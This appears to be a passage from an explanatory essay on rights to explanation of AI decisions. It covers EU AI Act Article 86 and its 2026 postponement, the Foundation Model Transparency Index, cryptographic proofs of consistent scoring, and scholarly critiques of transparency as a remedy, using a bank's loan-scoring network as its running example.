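Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person, such as a loan applicant, obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include checking a person's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*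 (2026) notes. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so for a loan it may add little to the GDPR and the credit directive. It could matter more to someone who loses a job or a school place after a person has made the final decision with an AI system's help.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postpones the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

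| Rule | Who must explain what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A company explains a solely automated decision to the person affected | Applies |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | A lender explains a partly or wholly automated credit check to the consumer | Due to apply through national laws since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Companies tell people that they are dealing with AI or with content it made | Applies |
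| AI Act, Article 13 | A supplier tells the bank how to interpret and use a high-risk system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank explains the system's role and the decision's main elements to the applicant | Not postponed itself, but depends on rules that are |

The EU did not postpone Article 86, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably be told that the bank's network does not yet count as high-risk.

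She might get a similar answer later, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs its network in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. That could depend largely on whether retraining the network counts as a significant design change.

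The EU says the delay was needed because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding but calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they only give the EU more time.

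The GDPR right may shrink too. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected in March to a separate proposal that would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal would also let companies refuse, delay or charge for information requests they considered abusive or excessive. EDRi thinks automated decisions could then become the norm in credit and employment, with human review reduced to a formality.

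### How much the developers disclose

These rights concern single decisions. Journalists, researchers and regulators also want to know how companies build and test the models that many other organisations rely on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much of this they disclose.

The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and how people use it and with what effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves with some help from AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand.

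The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Many companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders could not tell how much of a model's high test score came from training on the test questions.

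The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the new companies do not account for the whole fall. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies withheld facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

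A company can also give people access to its model without disclosing much about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download the weights of their main models, but averaged only 30 points because they revealed little about how they had made the models. A high score doesn't mean that anyone understands the model, either.

### What publishing the code would prove

None of these laws requires the bank to publish its source code. Kroll and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that doing so is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision was fair.

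Disclosing source code is often insufficient because code is hard to analyse, and experts may be unable to predict from it how a program will behave on every input. For a trained network, they can learn almost nothing from the code without the weights. An applicant also can't tell whether the published program is the one that scored her. CK had this kind of complaint, since she had an account of a calculation that did not seem to match the one the agency had used.

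Kroll and colleagues think publication is often unnecessary because cryptography offers another way to check. Before the bank scores anyone, it computes a short string of characters from its model and publishes the string. Nobody can read the model from the string, but if the bank later swaps in a different model, the mismatch will show. When the bank refuses the applicant, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof shows that the model used to compute the string, applied to her data, gives the score in her letter. Without seeing the rule, she learns that the bank judged her by one it had fixed in advance.

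Such a method would have exposed a company that described one calculation and used another. It could also protect the trade secret and keep applicants from gaming the model. But an unfair rule remains unfair even when a bank applies it consistently. A bank could use the same method to prove that its model meets another condition, such as not taking the applicant's district as an input, but someone has to choose the conditions.

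Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools of this kind cannot prevent discrimination by themselves, because its causes often lie in wider social processes. If loan officers in the past refused good borrowers from one district, the records will contain few successful loans there. A network trained on those records may penalize anything associated with living there, such as buying furniture at a local shop. The bank could prove that district is not an input, and residents would still do worse. To detect this, someone has to compare results for different groups, which requires a different kind of disclosure from publishing the code.

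### Who does the checking

Even accurate explanations may not reveal an unfair pattern if each goes to a different person. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that a right to an explanation leaves the individuals affected to hold companies to account, though most lack the time, money and expertise to do so. They call it a "transparency fallacy" to believe that such a right is an adequate remedy.

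Suppose the bank refuses 20% of applicants in most of the city and 30% of equally good applicants in one district. If 1,000 people from the district apply, it refuses 300, about 100 more than it would elsewhere. Each of the 300 receives a letter that truthfully cites a short credit history or a missed payment. No one can tell from their letter that they are among the extra 100, and even if all 300 corrected the problems cited, the next 1,000 applicants from the district would face the same odds. An auditor with a table of all the bank's decisions could find the difference in an afternoon.

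Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in measures that do not depend on a complaint, such as assessing a system's risks before anyone uses it, certification, and stronger oversight by public bodies. EU lawmakers have moved some way in this direction. The 2026 amendment lets national bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market. The Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises and explain them, and can fine those that refuse up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. The office mainly supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, so the bank's scoring network would normally fall to a national authority. Since the duties to document high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, an equality body that asked about the network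 now might find little documentation.

People may lack power as well as expertise and time. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and the first is that it can be disconnected from power. If the people who learn of a wrong cannot stop it, disclosure may only make them cynical. Other limits concern the disclosure itself. A company can bury the important document under thousands of others, or publish an accurate picture of a system that it changes the following week. Publication can also expose people's private data or, as with open weights, help attackers. Ananny and Crawford also object that the ideal equates seeing a system with understanding it, and they suggest looking at the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of only inside the model.

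A criminal case in the United States shows how little a warning can change. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, recounts that a Wisconsin judge ruled out probation for a man because a secret program, COMPAS, rated him likely to reoffend. The man challenged its use. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score was "not determinative". It also required courts that use the program in future to attach a written notice that it is proprietary and has limited accuracy. The notice may make a careful judge more cautious, but the program remains secret, so later defendants learn that it scored them without getting anything they can dispute.

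The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that when governments use algorithms, open-government laws, which let citizens request official records, do less than intended to spread information and improve how officials govern.

### When experts must explain themselves to the public

The criticisms so far are that disclosure achieves too little. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demanding disclosure can also make decisions worse. Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can follow. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they can mislead it by inventing a more presentable reason, or they can limit themselves to decisions that the public will find easy to understand. Nguyen worries more about the second response, because the experts stop using some of what they know.

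An experienced loan officer might recognise that a boatbuilder's low winter income is normal for the trade. If she has to justify every decision on a form that any customer or manager can check, she may instead apply a rule about monthly income and refuse a good borrower. Nguyen accepts that the same form would also stop an officer from favouring her friends. An institution that requires such public reasons to reduce bias may therefore have to accept losing some of its staff's skilled judgement.

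The argument applies only partly to AI systems. A bank that must explain its refusals might drop inputs that improve its predictions but sound strange in a letter. Rudin's evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy may be small for tables of financial data. Nguyen's case for deferring to experts also depends on their having good reasons that outsiders cannot follow. When the bank's own engineer cannot say why the network refused someone, demanding reasons does not threaten any expert's judgment. The network may have learned a pattern as sound as the loan officer's knowledge of boatbuilders, or a quirk of the records, and the bank cannot claim an expert's discretion until it knows which.

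A regulator can also reduce the conflict by choosing who receives the explanation. Another experienced lender could judge the officer's reasoning about boatbuilders without the officer simplifying it. The Court of Justice similarly directed disputed trade secrets to a court or regulator, although judges and regulators may also need expert help.

### Trusting the institutions instead

Most people rely on inspectors and professional bodies for things they cannot check themselves, such as whether a lift is safe. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) proposes treating AI the same way. He argues that trust requires transparency, but that methods for opening the black box have so far done little to make it less opaque to most observers. He concludes that we should try to make the whole arrangement around an AI system trustworthy, including the people and organisations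 that build, use and supervise it.

This changes what the applicant needs to know. She cannot judge the network, but she might be able to find out who tests it, whether the bank pays them, what they found last year and whether the bank acted on it. A short public document can answer these questions about people truthfully and in words she understands. The proposal therefore still requires disclosure, but about the institution rather than the model. If the auditors' reports are secret, she has no more reason to trust the auditors than the bank.

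Disclosure also cannot make up for what the institutions themselves don't know. Lift inspectors understand how lifts work, but even an honest and independent auditor of a neural network may know little more than its past error rates.

### What disclosure can still do

Defenders of disclosure can accept much of this criticism and still give three reasons for requiring it.

One argument for disclosure is that people behave better when they expect others to find out what they do. Chesterman makes this point about oversight in general, which encourages good conduct as well as punishing bad. In two of his examples, companies knew that officials were watching and arranged what they would see. Volkswagen wrote code that gamed emissions tests, so that its cars seemed cleaner than they were in normal use. Uber built a version of its app that identified users who behaved like regulators, to limit the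 evidence they could collect. Disclosure deters such conduct only if someone can check what is disclosed against the system people actually use.

The Transparency Index offers some evidence that attention changes what companies publish. When its researchers asked developers to submit reports for the 2024 edition, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The lower scores a year later suggest that this kind of pressure does not last without legal backing. The index measures only what companies say about their conduct, so it cannot show whether the conduct improved.

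Another reason is that a few experts can use information on behalf of everyone else. This is the best answer to Edwards and Veale, since the 300 refused applicants do not each have to find the pattern if one researcher can. ProPublica could study COMPAS without its code because Florida officials released defendants' scores, which reporters compared with later arrests. This allowed a public argument about racial bias, although the formula stayed secret and outsiders had to guess whether it used race. Chesterman adds that courts can order a company to reveal a secret and call experts to explain a complicated system. He thinks neither measure is enough for systems that are opaque by nature, and that some decisions should perhaps not be left to machines.

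The third reason is that people often cannot contest a decision without knowing what it relied on. The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions. If the bank counted a missed payment by another customer with the same name, the applicant must learn this before she can correct the mistake. A zero-knowledge proof would not help her, because it would confirm that the bank had applied its rule correctly to the wrong data.

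Some challenges to an automated decision require less disclosure than others. A loan applicant who wants a person to reconsider her case with new evidence about her income needs to know only that a machine made the first decision and whom to ask. But the reviewer needs a reason to depart from the score. A reviewer who sees only a low number, and who will be blamed if the loan goes bad, is likely to confirm the first decision.

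### A second look

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) combines several of these points to explain why people accept or reject the power that AI systems have over them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. Accuracy does not guarantee this belief, because even correct decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why the system made them. Abiri therefore calls opacity a defect of legitimacy as well as an engineering problem.

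The defect can be cured without explaining every output. Where an explanation is impossible, Abiri would accept stable published principles that state what a system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. Abiri also warns that disclosing a fault without offering any path to improvement can lower trust, and calls publication without constraint "legitimacy-washing".

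Abiri cites a study that points to a danger in aiming at legitimacy in this sense. Fu, Xu and Zhang found in 2021 that people in China regarded policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when the government put them into legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. Published rules and an official tone can make people more willing to accept a power that they still cannot challenge. For example, a bank might get fewer complaints after it publishes a rulebook, even if it still refuses the same people.

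Abiri proposes combining publication with two other measures. The rules for important systems should come from bodies the public already recognises as entitled to make them, such as legislatures or regulators, because a company cannot justify its power with a code of conduct it wrote itself. People should also have a "credible second look", in which someone impartial reconsiders a decision by a known deadline, gives reasons, and can provide a remedy.

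Besides rereading the refused applicant's file, a reviewer would need the power to run the network on altered versions of her application, see how it treats other people from her district, and order the bank to decide again. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rules as well as the outcomes. If the reviewer finds that her district lowered her score and the bank responds only by granting her loan, it will go on refusing her neighbours.
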